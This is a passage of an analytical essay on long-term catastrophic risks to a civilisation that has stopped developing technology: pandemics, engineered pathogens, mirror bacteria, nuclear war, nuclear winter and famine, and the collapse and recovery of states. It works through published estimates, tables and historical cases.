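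The simulations have a thinner tail. When the yearly probability halves from 0.2% to 0.1%, the toll rises only from 170 million to 220 million, whereas on Marani and colleagues' curve the intensity would rise 2.6-fold. But Madhav and colleagues warn that people might behave very differently in an extreme pandemic. Governments might impose mass quarantines that save many lives, or society might collapse and many more people die.

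### Why a natural pandemic would probably leave survivors

Biology and geography are a better guide to extinction than these curves. An epidemic usually ends before it has infected everyone, because people who have recovered or died no longer catch the disease. In the standard model, in which everyone mixes freely, the share *s* who are never infected satisfies

s = exp(−R(1 − s)),

where *R* is the number of people each case infects at the start. If *R* is 3, about 6% of people escape infection, which today would be nearly 500 million. A more contagious disease would miss far fewer, but real populations do not mix freely.

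Isolation can protect whole societies. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa closed its ports, and nobody there died of the influenza. In neighbouring Western Samoa, where officials let a ship with sick passengers dock, about a fifth of the population died.

Diseases also tend to spread less well if they kill or disable people before those people can infect others. When Australia released the myxoma virus to control rabbits in 1950, it killed more than 99% of those it infected. Within a few years, milder strains had become common because rabbits infected with them lived longer and passed them on, and the rabbits then evolved resistance. This offers less protection against a disease such as HIV, which can spread for years before it kills. Even so, a large population contains many people with unusual immune systems. About 1% of Europeans, for example, carry two copies of a gene variant that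 makes them highly resistant to most strains of HIV.

ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. Even in the Americas, the hardest case, millions of people remained after a century of new diseases and conquest. A commenter on the forum essay points out that this disaster could hardly happen again on the same scale, because it required two large populations that had been separate for thousands of years, one of which carried many diseases new to the other.

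### What could make the danger worse

Modern travel weakens the protection of distance. Madhav and colleagues describe a Hong Kong hotel guest who infected ten other people with SARS, a severe respiratory disease, in 2003. Six of them flew abroad, and within days of the first reported case in Hong Kong there were outbreaks in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto.

New diseases may also appear more often. Nearly all modern pandemics began when an animal pathogen infected people, and intensive livestock farming, hunting and deforestation create more opportunities for such infections. Marani and colleagues calculate that if new diseases emerged three times as often, an epidemic like that of 1918 would come about once every 292 years instead of every 879. A world without transformative technology could continue these practices for millennia, although a smaller population would need less farmland and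 fewer animals.

Manheim (2018), in *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, argues that the near absence of catastrophic pandemics from history is weaker evidence of safety than earlier researchers assumed. The surviving records are a biased sample, and the risk changes as people change how they live. These are good reasons to distrust any estimate that assumes a constant rate of pandemics over 10,000 years. They are weaker reasons to doubt that some people would survive, because faster travel does not stop an island from closing its ports once people know about a disease.

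A pandemic could be more dangerous if it coincided with another disaster. War can make an epidemic worse, as when attacks on health workers disrupted the response to the Ebola outbreak that began in the Congolese province of North Kivu in 2018. In an industrial country, a disease that kept enough workers at home could interrupt supplies of food, water and electricity. Those interruptions would threaten organised civilisation well before they threatened the survival of the species.

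### What present-day medicine changes

A world that kept today's medicine would be much better protected than any society before the 20th century. Doctors can cure most cases of plague with antibiotics if treatment starts early, so the Black Death could not recur in the same form. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, which had killed some 300 million people in the 20th century alone. Clean water and sewers prevent most cholera, and surveillance lets governments isolate cases before an outbreak spreads.

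*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) finds 13 epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths between 1900 and 1960 but only one between 1960 and 2015, a fall from 0.21 to 0.02 per year. But the count exaggerates the improvement because it leaves out HIV/AIDS, which has killed more than 40 million people.

Much of the world does not yet fully benefit from existing methods. After adjusting for age, Madhav and colleagues expect pandemics to kill 7 people per 10,000 each year in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 1.5 in the countries around the North Atlantic. If every region had the lower rate, the world total would be about half the present estimate. Achieving this would require money and competent government, but no new technology.

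Pathogens would keep evolving after technology stopped advancing. Laboratories could still make new vaccines by known methods, as they do every year for influenza. Antibiotics are a bigger problem, because bacteria become resistant to them and chemists discovered most of today's classes before 1990. A world that found no new antibiotics would have to use the existing ones very sparingly, or surgery and childbirth would slowly become more dangerous again.

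Preparedness could also lapse. Madhav and colleagues describe a cycle in which governments spend money after a crisis and lose interest once it has passed. If severe pandemics came only once in several generations, each generation would have to pay for vaccine factories and disease monitoring that it might never use.

### Deliberate and accidental release

We can learn little from natural epidemics about those that people cause. Several governments have built biological weapons. Japan's army experimented on prisoners and spread disease in China during the 1930s and 1940s, and the United States ran a programme from 1943 until President Nixon ended it in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, and nearly every country has joined. But it has no inspectors, and talks on adding checks failed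 in 2001. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people.

No state programme is known to have caused a pandemic. A contagious weapon could easily infect the country that released it, so governments have had good reason not to use one, but a small group with apocalyptic beliefs might not care. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose leaders hoped to wipe out almost everyone else, tried to make a biological weapon in the 1990s and failed, though it did kill people with nerve gas.

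A pandemic could also start by accident. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 closely resembled strains from the 1950s, which led many virologists to suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from an animal or a laboratory.

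This history is too short and too secret to support a firm estimate. Forecasts of extinction from engineered pathogens over roughly the next century range from the superforecasters' 0.01% to Ord's 3.3%. Forecasters have to judge how likely a release is, how likely it is to become a pandemic, and how likely that pandemic is to leave no survivors. If the plausible range for each judgement spans a factor of ten, the final estimates can differ by a factor of a thousand. Forecasters also disagree about how powerful biotechnology will become and how many people will have access to it. If technology stopped advancing, much of that uncertainty would disappear, but secret programmes and laboratory accidents would remain possible.

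### What a halt would prevent

Mirror bacteria are a danger that a halt could prevent. Living things make their proteins almost entirely from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA from "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the reverse forms. Nobody has made one, but in December 2024 an international group of 38 researchers warned that mirror bacteria might evade many of the immune defences of humans, animals and plants (Axios, *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"*, 2024). Natural predators might also fail to control them. The usual reasons for expecting survivors of a pandemic would then be weaker, because the bacteria could spread through the environment and destroy crops as well as infect people.

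Two members of the group wrote on Think Global Health that scientists could build such organisms within 10 to 30 years. The molecular biologist Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules, replies in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that such organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". However, laboratories have already made some of the parts, such as enzymes that can copy mirrored genetic material, according to a March 2026 assessment by the United Nations' scientific advisory board quoted in BBC Science Focus.

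A world that stopped developing technology today would therefore have no mirror bacteria, but it would keep those enzymes and everything biologists already know about altering ordinary microbes. It would also forgo future defences, such as vaccines that protect against whole families of viruses. As Bostrom's conjecture implies, the halt would have to be nearly complete.

### Pandemics over ten thousand years

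At the rates in the second table, a world that lasted 10,000 years would have between 80 and 300 pandemics as severe as Covid-19, and between about 10 and 40 as severe as the 1918 influenza. The simulated pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, about 4% of the roughly 60 million who die each year from all causes. The world's population continued to grow in the decade after 1918, and a world with replacement fertility could absorb such losses indefinitely.

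A pandemic that killed a third of humanity would shrink the population only as much as about 36 years of decline at 1.5 children per woman, but it would be far worse for the people who lived through it and might break the supply chains that industry depends on. If births then exceeded deaths by 0.5% of the population a year, the population would recover in about 80 years. Natural pandemics of this size might occur once in several thousand years, or much less often if the log-normal curve is more accurate.

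Engineered pathogens could end such a world. If the risk stayed constant at the tournament experts' level of 1% by 2100, humanity would have an even chance of going extinct within about 5,400 years. At the superforecasters' level, reaching an even chance would take about 540,000 years.

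## Nuclear weapons

A world that stopped developing technology would still have nuclear weapons and the knowledge to build more, whereas the worst engineered pathogen may not have been made yet. Nuclear weapons are therefore the clearest case of a state risk. If the yearly chance of nuclear war stays constant, even at a low level, war becomes nearly certain over a long enough period.

### The arsenals in 2026

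The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that nine countries had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired and waiting to be dismantled. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bomber bases, and crews could launch between 2,100 and 2,200 of those at short notice. Russia had 5,420 warheads in all, the United States 5,042 and China 620.

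The world total of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, and most of the decline since then happened in the 1990s, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). The total still falls a little each year, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they retired long ago. The number available for use is rising. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the increase during 2025 at about 130, though part of that comes from better information about Russia. It was the ninth yearly increase in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). China is expanding fastest and could pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would still be only a quarter of the present Russian or American stockpile.

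No treaty now limits the two largest nuclear arsenals, those of Russia and the United States. New START, the last in a series of agreements that began in 1972, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the limits informally for another year, but the United States never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Russia's foreign minister then told parliament that Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did.

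The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. China has long refused to negotiate until the other two make deep cuts. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), the Chinese president left that condition out of his statement, which may or may not signal a change. The association's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the five oldest nuclear powers have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without any tangible result.

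### Estimating the yearly chance of war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. A standard rule for events that have not happened in *n* years puts the yearly chance at 1/(*n* + 2), which for 81 years is 1.2%. A similar rule, which counts half an event instead of one, gives 0.6%. The choice of rule matters this much because the record contains so little information. Going 81 years without nuclear use would be unsurprising whether the yearly chance were 1% or 0.1%, since the probability would be 44% in the first case and 92% in the second. The record also mixes very different periods, including several years when only one country had the bomb.

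In one near miss in 1960, an American radar in Greenland mistook the rising Moon for a Soviet missile attack. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war. In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) considered crises, accidents and conventional wars that might have escalated, and concluded that the expected probability of a nuclear war over the previous 66 years was above 50%, which works out at more than 1% a year.

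How close each incident came to war is hard to judge. President Kennedy thought the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had been between a third and a half. His adviser McGeorge Bundy later put it at no more than 1 in 100. Neither knew when he made his estimate that a Soviet submarine had come close to firing a nuclear torpedo. If each of the 60 incidents had carried a 10% chance of war, the world would have had about a 1 in 560 chance of avoiding war in all of them, so the average must have been well below 10%. But averages of 1% and 0.1% are both believable.

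Engineers face a similar problem with reactors that have never melted down, and they often use a fault tree. They start from the failure, work back through the events that would have to come first, and combine the probabilities. Martin Hellman, an American cryptographer, did a simple version of this for nuclear deterrence in 2008. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. One of them did, which gives a rate of 2% a year. He then guessed that such a crisis had a 10 to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that this use had the same chance of growing into a full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.02 to 0.5% chance of full-scale war each year. That 25-fold range comes entirely from the two guesses, and the calculation leaves out other routes, such as a war between India and Pakistan.

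In the largest survey of specialists, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, or roughly 0.24% and 0.05% a year. Participants typically spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words to explain their answers. They thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause by a small margin. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe.

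Few of those experts lived in East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of these wars might start. Surveys have also often produced different estimates. In 1997 a small group of nuclear experts gave a 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 50 years. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar's office asked 79 security specialists about the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the next ten years. The median answer was 20%, but individual answers ranged from 0 to 100% (Scouras 2019, *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*). No attack occurred, which was the more likely outcome under a 20% forecast.

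Later work has not resolved the question. Carnegie Endowment (2025) ran a pilot study to measure how much skilled forecasters and nuclear specialists disagree, and treated the disagreement as a sign of how uncertain the forecasts are. An article drawn from the 2024 survey, summarised in the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, gives the same medians as before.

| Estimate | Event | Chance per year |
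|---|---|---|
| Peace since 1945 | any nuclear attack | 0.6–1.2% |
| Lundgren | nuclear war | over 1% |
| Hellman | full-scale war after a crisis like Cuba | 0.02–0.5% |
| Experts, 1997 | use in combat | 0.7% |
| Lugar survey, 2005 | any nuclear attack | 2.2% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | a tenth of humanity killed | 0.11% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | at least 10 million deaths | 0.24% |
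| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | at least 10 million deaths | 0.05% |

Estimates of nuclear risk differ partly because they cover different events. A single bomb on a city is more likely than a war that kills a tenth of humanity, and the higher figures mostly refer to the smaller events. For a war that kills tens of millions or more, an annual probability between 0.05% and 0.5% seems reasonable, with 1% as a pessimistic case.

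### What those rates add up to

| Yearly chance | War within 100 years | War within 1,000 years | Years until an even chance | Average number in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 690 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 99.3% | 140 | 5 |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.99% | 69 | 10 |

(The last column assumes that countries rebuild their arsenals after each war.)

The chance of such a war within 1,000 years is 38% even at the superforecasters' rate, the lowest survey figure above, and 91% at the experts' rate.

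These figures assume that the yearly chance of war is known. Uncertainty about that chance makes a long peace more likely than they suggest. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The average is about 0.5%, but the chance of 1,000 years without a war is 45%, compared with less than 1% if the rate were 0.5% for certain. Nearly all of that 45% comes from the possibility that deterrence is much safer than it looks. After 500 years without a war, an observer who began with even odds should be over 99% confident in the lower rate. After only 81 years, the same observer should still give the higher rate about a 31% chance.

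### From burning cities to famine

A nuclear war could kill far more people through hunger than through the explosions, including people thousands of kilometres from the nearest target. Climate scientists have studied this since 1983 under the name nuclear winter.

The Hiroshima bomb, with a yield of 15 kilotons, burned about 13 square kilometres of the city. Burning wood, plastic and fuel give off soot, and a large enough fire heats the air enough to carry the soot up several kilometres. Rain washes most smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. But if soot gets above the clouds, sunlight warms it and it rises into the stratosphere, where no rain falls. It can stay there for years while winds spread it around the world.

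Soot absorbs sunlight, so less light reaches the ground and the surface cools. Toon and colleagues (2019) calculated that a war between India and Pakistan that put 16 to 36 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere would cool the Earth by 2 to 5°C and reduce rainfall by 15 to 30%. For comparison, the planet at the height of the last ice age was about 6°C colder than before industrialisation. Crops would have less light and water and a shorter season between frosts.

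For *Global food insecurity and famine*, a 2022 paper in Nature Food, Xia and colleagues put six amounts of soot into a climate model, fed the resulting weather into models of crops and fisheries, and calculated how many people each country could feed. For the figures below, they assumed that international trade would stop, that people would eat half of the grain normally fed to livestock, and that each country would give just enough food to as many people as it could and none to the rest.

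| Combatants | Weapons used | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
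| India and Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, the calories from the world's main crops fall by about 90% within three or four years. These results are the source of the widely quoted estimates that a war between India and Pakistan would kill over 2 billion people and one between the United States and Russia over 5 billion.

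The first of those figures assumes a war that the two countries could not fight today. Together they have about 360 warheads, most of which probably have yields well below 100 kilotons. The 16-million-tonne scenario seems closer to what they could do now, and it leaves nearly a billion people without food. The American and Russian scenario uses no more warheads than those countries have stockpiled, but more than they have deployed, and it assumes the warheads hit targets that burn. A war fought mainly against missile silos would produce much less soot.

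The famine figures also don't include some things people might do to save themselves, such as switching to hardier crops or continuing some trade. But few governments would share out food as efficiently as in the model, which also leaves out looting, refugees and shortages of fertiliser and diesel.

Soot would also damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates the additional deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia, using simulations with 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot. Even the smaller war causes thousands of deaths, and the effects last for a century because the damage to people's skin is permanent. These deaths would be a tiny fraction of those from the famine.

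### The dispute over soot

All these results depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated the fires instead of assuming an amount of soot. For 100 weapons of 15 kilotons, the smallest war in the table, they found that the fires would make about 3.7 million tonnes of soot but lift only about 0.2 million into the stratosphere, so the cooling would be slight and brief.

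Alan Robock, Owen Toon and Charles Bardeen, longtime nuclear winter researchers, objected that Reisner's team at Los Alamos had modelled a suburb of Atlanta, which has far less to burn per square metre than the centre of Delhi or Karachi. They added that the simulation stopped too early and left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses, which would push smoke higher. Reisner's team replied with simulations that used more fuel and still found little soot at great heights. In 2020 a group at another weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, got results that partly supported both sides. In its simulations, smoke stayed low and rain soon removed it when there was little fuel on the ground, but dense fuel sent up enough soot to cool the planet for several years.

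Evidence for nuclear winter from real fires is mixed. When Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991, some scientists feared that the smoke would disrupt farming across Asia, but it did not rise high enough to do so. In 2017 smoke from forest fires in British Columbia did reach the stratosphere, and sunlight then lifted it from about 12 to 23 km within two months. This confirmed one important step in the theory, although the fires sent up only about 0.3 million tonnes of smoke, and little of it was soot.

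At Congress's request, the US National Academies reviewed the question in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Their committee examined each step from the choice of targets to the effects on society and found large uncertainties throughout, especially in how much material would burn and how high the soot would rise. It did not side with either camp, and called for better data on what modern cities contain and for several research groups to compare their models by running the same scenarios.

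The dispute matters less for the largest wars than for the smallest. Reisner's result is about 4% of the 5 million tonnes of soot that Xia and colleagues assume for the same war. If the same percentage held for a war between the United States and Russia, 6 million tonnes would still reach the stratosphere, slightly more than in the mildest famine scenario. About 250 million people would go without food, in addition to the 360 million killed directly. If a fifth of the soot rose, the famine would threaten between 1.4 and 2.1 billion people.

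### Why some people would probably survive

Scouras lists four fears that nuclear weapons could end the human species. In 1942 physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it could not. In the 1950s people feared worldwide fallout, in the 1970s the loss of the ozone layer, and from 1983 nuclear winter. Scouras thinks few scientists now regard any of these as an extinction threat, and writes that there is "simply no credible scenario in which humans do not survive".

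Fallout is deadly near a ground explosion, but it decays quickly. As a rule of thumb, the radiation falls tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. After two days it is about 1% of its level in the first hour, and after two weeks about 0.1%. People who can shelter for a few weeks have a good chance of avoiding a fatal dose.

Famine would reach more people, but not everyone equally. Most of the likely targets are in the Northern Hemisphere, and the Southern Hemisphere would cool less because it has more ocean. Xia and colleagues found that even in the 150-million-tonne scenario, Australia could feed its population, mainly on wheat, and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries. A 2022 study by Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson found that Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu were also among the places most likely to keep producing enough food. These countries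 would still struggle without imported fuel and spare parts. But even in the table's worst case, over a billion people would survive worldwide, and extinction would require food production to fail almost everywhere for years.

This conclusion assumes arsenals like today's. A world that lasted for millennia could build far larger ones with existing knowledge, and the United States and the Soviet Union once had nearly six times as many warheads as exist now. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard described a bomb encased in cobalt, whose fallout would remain dangerous for years instead of weeks. As far as anyone knows, no country has built one, but a government could build one without any new discovery. Combatants might also release biological weapons, or bomb the southern countries that other survivors would depend on.

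Repeated nuclear wars would make humanity's survival less certain. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament expected catastrophic nuclear wars at a rate that implies about 11 in 10,000 years, and their answers imply that each would have a 7% chance of causing extinction. If both figures held for the whole period, humanity would have a 46% chance of surviving all the wars. The superforecasters' answers imply about five wars with a 2% chance each, which leaves a 90% chance of survival. Organised civilisation would be less likely to survive than the species, because the United States, Russia and their allies contain much of the industry on which everyone else depends.

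### Lowering the risk without new technology

People can reduce this danger with agreements alone. The number of warheads has fallen by 83% since 1986. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited thousands of Soviet warheads and had sent them all to Russia by 1996. Brazil and Argentina gave up programmes that might have led to weapons.

Smaller precautions could help too. Williams and colleagues asked experts about six policies, and the median expert thought that adopting all six would halve the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. The two favourites, neither of which needs an invention, were a secure communications network linking the leaders of every nuclear-armed state, and reviews in which each state looks for ways its own weapons might go off by accident or mistake. The experts gave each only a 15% chance of adoption, but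 thought $500 million of funding could raise this to 25% for the network and 30% for the reviews.

Scouras warns that cutting arsenals could make war more likely, because governments may be careful out of fear of total destruction. Cuts still look worthwhile, because in Xia's results the war with 100 small weapons kills about a twentieth as many people as the one with 4,400 larger ones. Reducing arsenals to that level would save lives on average unless it made war about twenty times as likely. For a world that needs to avoid extinction and collapse over thousands of years, the size of the worst war matters even more than the average.

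Disarmament is also easier to reverse than a death toll. The United States stores roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads, according to Kristensen and colleagues, so it could rebuild its arsenal quickly. Even without such a stock, a capable country could start again from published physics. The Manhattan Project took about three years, and its scientists began without knowing whether a bomb would work. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 2009 that the major powers in a disarmed world would keep plans to rearm at short notice, and that in a crisis each would fear being the second to rearm. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has made other governments less willing to give up weapons in return for promises.

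Rearming would take weeks or months, whereas leaders today may have minutes to decide whether a radar warning is real. A disarmed world would therefore have almost no risk of war by false alarm, and diplomats would have time to act in a crisis. Some of the skill needed to build a bomb might also fade. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing a bomb depends on judgement that people learn by practice, so if nobody built or tested weapons for a few generations, a new programme would have to relearn much of it. That would be more likely to delay a government than to stop it, particularly if the world relied on breeder reactors for electricity and was producing plutonium every day.

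The world would have to cut the yearly risk to about 1/35 of the experts' estimate, and keep it there, to have an even chance of going 10,000 years without a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people. Adopting the six policies would halve the risk. Reducing it much further would probably require nearly complete disarmament, with inspections that continued through every change of government and alliance. The series of American and Russian arms control agreements that ended in February 2026 lasted 54 years.

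## Collapse and recovery

Some people would probably survive even repeated nuclear wars, but any such war, or a severe enough pandemic, might cause a global collapse. Whether the collapse would end a civilization without transformative technology or only interrupt it depends on what the survivors could rebuild.

### How long states last

No global collapse has ever happened, so the nearest evidence comes from the ends of individual states. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and his colleagues studied 324 states from before 1800. They used survival analysis, which compares the number of states that ended at each age with the number that had reached it. The risk of ending rose steeply over a state's first two centuries and then levelled off.

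A state older than two centuries faces a high risk of collapse, but that risk no longer grows with age, and a few states have lasted far longer than the rest. People's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), so few live past 100. The headline of Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) is misleading, because 200 years is the age at which a state's risk stops rising.

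Kemp (2025), in *Goliath's Curse*, a history of societal collapse, puts the average lifespan of states higher, at 326 years, but that of empires larger than a million square kilometres at only 155 years. One Chinese dynasty lasted four years and the Byzantine Empire more than a thousand. Kemp was also one of Scheffer's co-authors, so the two works are not independent evidence.

*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) gives start and end dates for over 440 states since 3100 BCE. Most of these endings were not collapses. An "end" can mean that every institution broke down, that a general seized the Chinese throne, or that Rome changed from a republic to an empire. Kemp reserves "societal collapse" for cases in which government, economy and population break down together, fairly quickly and for a long time.

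It is less certain that states become more likely to end as they age than that they eventually end. An earlier study by Samuel Arbesman of 42 empires before 600 CE found that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. Scheffer's sample is much larger, but short-lived states leave fewer records, and *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* warns that historical datasets may favour long-lived ones. If historians have missed many states that failed within a few decades, young states look safer than they were, and part of the apparent rise in risk with age is due to missing records.

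When a state ends, another usually takes over its people and land. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* presents a computer model of farming states in Europe, Asia and Africa. In the model, about 30% of states collapse from within and growing neighbours annex the rest. The largest empires all collapse from within, because hardly any rival is big enough to conquer them. If today's 205 states had average lifespans of 326 years and ended independently of one another, one would end about every 19 months. The world could continue like that for as long as other states replaced those that ended, so the short lives of states are little evidence against a long-lived world. A global collapse needs a cause that affects nearly all states at once.

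### Falling returns to complexity

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter proposed a cause of collapse that could affect any complex society. *Theories and Models* (Roman, 2023), a review of research on collapse, summarises his account. Tainter defines collapse as a rapid, significant loss of an established level of complexity, which includes specialised jobs, layers of officials, laws and trade networks.

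Societies add complexity to solve problems. They raise an army against invaders, appoint officials to collect taxes for the army, and dig canals against drought. Each solution then takes labour and energy for as long as people maintain it. Societies tend to use the most rewarding solutions first, so later ones require more labour and energy for less benefit. Eventually a society uses most of its surplus to maintain what it already has, and it collapses after a drought or invasion that it would once have survived.

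Ancient Rome is the standard example. Its early conquests brought in so much wealth that citizens stopped paying taxes. Later wars against Germanic tribes cost more than they returned, and the larger territory needed more soldiers and administrators. Emperors covered the shortfall for a time by putting less silver in the coins.

Roman prefers Tainter's account to theories that attribute collapse to a single drought, invasion or class conflict. Societies face such troubles repeatedly, so a good theory has to explain why a society survived the earlier ones. Tainter's theory does this, but it is hard to test because researchers have no agreed measure of complexity or the benefits it brings.

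Tainter's account is worrying for a world without transformative technology, which would have all the costs of maintaining an industrial society but could not count on a new source of cheap energy to meet them. But societies can also simplify on purpose. Tainter later gave the example of the Byzantine Empire. After it lost its richest provinces in the 7th century, its rulers cut the cost of the army by giving soldiers land in place of much of their pay, and the empire lasted another 800 years.

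### Why a global collapse would be different

After a local collapse, people can get help, trade and knowledge from elsewhere. The city of Rome shrank from about a million people to 30,000, but the eastern half of the empire continued. Around 1200 BCE, a network of states in the eastern Mediterranean fell in less than a century, which is the closest precedent for the collapse of a connected world. Greeks lost the ability to write for several hundred years. They regained it by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a trading people whose cities had survived.

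Collapse has sometimes helped ordinary people. *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp, reports that by the end of the Western Roman Empire, its inhabitants were 8 cm shorter than they would have been if earlier trends had continued, and that people grew taller again after it fell. In Somalia, infant mortality fell by 24% in the decade after the government collapsed in 1991. But that comparison leaves out the famine of 1991–92, which killed more than 200,000 people, and Somalis could still trade with countries that had not collapsed.

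About 90% of the people in the Roman Empire were farmers, who could keep feeding themselves when the government failed. More than half of humanity now lives in cities. The average European uses about 230,000 calories of energy a day, including fuel and electricity, compared with about 4,000 for an ice-age forager. Kemp compares civilisation to a ladder whose rungs break away once people have climbed them, according to a review of his book in The Irish Times (2025). He thinks a plague like the Black Death would make the modern world "fall apart in a way that medieval Europe did not". The reviewer finds his conclusions overblown, and antibiotics would probably stop that disease. Even so, a breakdown of transport would harm a city that depends on distant farms more than it would have harmed a medieval village.

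### Enough people to start again

In the first months after a global collapse, subsistence farmers and foragers would be among the best placed to survive, because they already produce their own food. Baum and colleagues also include people in military bunkers and private shelters, and anyone who could reach a library with books on growing crops and purifying water.

The survivors would then have to be numerous enough for the population to last. Biologists define a minimum viable population as the smallest isolated group with a high chance, usually above 90%, of surviving for many generations. Published estimates for humans range from 150 to 40,000, partly because the number needed depends on the surroundings. A prepared refuge with good land might need only 100 to 500 people, and groups of perhaps 70 may have founded the first populations of the Americas and Polynesia. Some biologists doubt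 that any fixed minimum exists.

Inbreeding is one reason small groups fail. If *N* people have children in each generation, the group loses about 1/(2*N*) of its genetic variety each time. Over 100 generations, or about 3,000 years, a group with 150 parents loses 28% of its variety, whereas one with 40,000 loses about 0.1%. Small groups are also vulnerable to chance, since a single storm, feud or epidemic can kill most of their members, or one generation may happen to have very few girls.

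Even the highest estimate is 0.0005% of the present population. A disaster that killed 99.9% of people would leave about 8 million, or 200 times that estimate. Where the survivors live matters more than how many there are, since if they were split into groups of a few hundred in a hundred distant bunkers, people from different bunkers could not have children together. If one group of 40,000 lived on a continent and grew by 1% a year, it would number 10 million after about 550 years.

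### Farming

Foraging has never fed more than several million people. If hundreds of millions survived a collapse, most of them would have to keep farming or starve. A much smaller population might find plenty of wild food and let farming lapse, perhaps for a long time.

Unlike the first farmers, survivors would know that farming works, and they could look for crops and livestock that people have improved over thousands of years. Some modern varieties do poorly without industrial chemicals, but Baum and colleagues expect older ones to yield far more than wild plants. These advantages would fade if nobody used them, because domesticated plants can die out without people to sow them.

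Industrial farming would also leave problems such as salty or thin soil and a shortage of easily mined phosphorus. The soil would recover slowly while people left it alone. Based on the reserve figures given earlier, phosphorus would be a serious problem only if the collapse came centuries from now, and a population a tenth as large would need a tenth as much.

Climate could delay farming for much longer. For the past million years, cold periods have alternated with warm ones that come about every 100,000 years and last about 15,000. People have had roughly their present mental abilities for 250,000 to 300,000 years. That time includes three warm periods, but farming began only in the latest, which has had an unusually stable climate. From this, Baum and colleagues guess that roughly one warm period in three suits farming, though they caution that the data are too sparse to rely on.

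Climate models suggest that past and future greenhouse gas emissions will prolong the present warm period by 30,000 to 500,000 years. Survivors of a collapse would therefore have plenty of time before the ice returned, but the early centuries might be hot, with spreading deserts and less predictable weather than farmers are used to.

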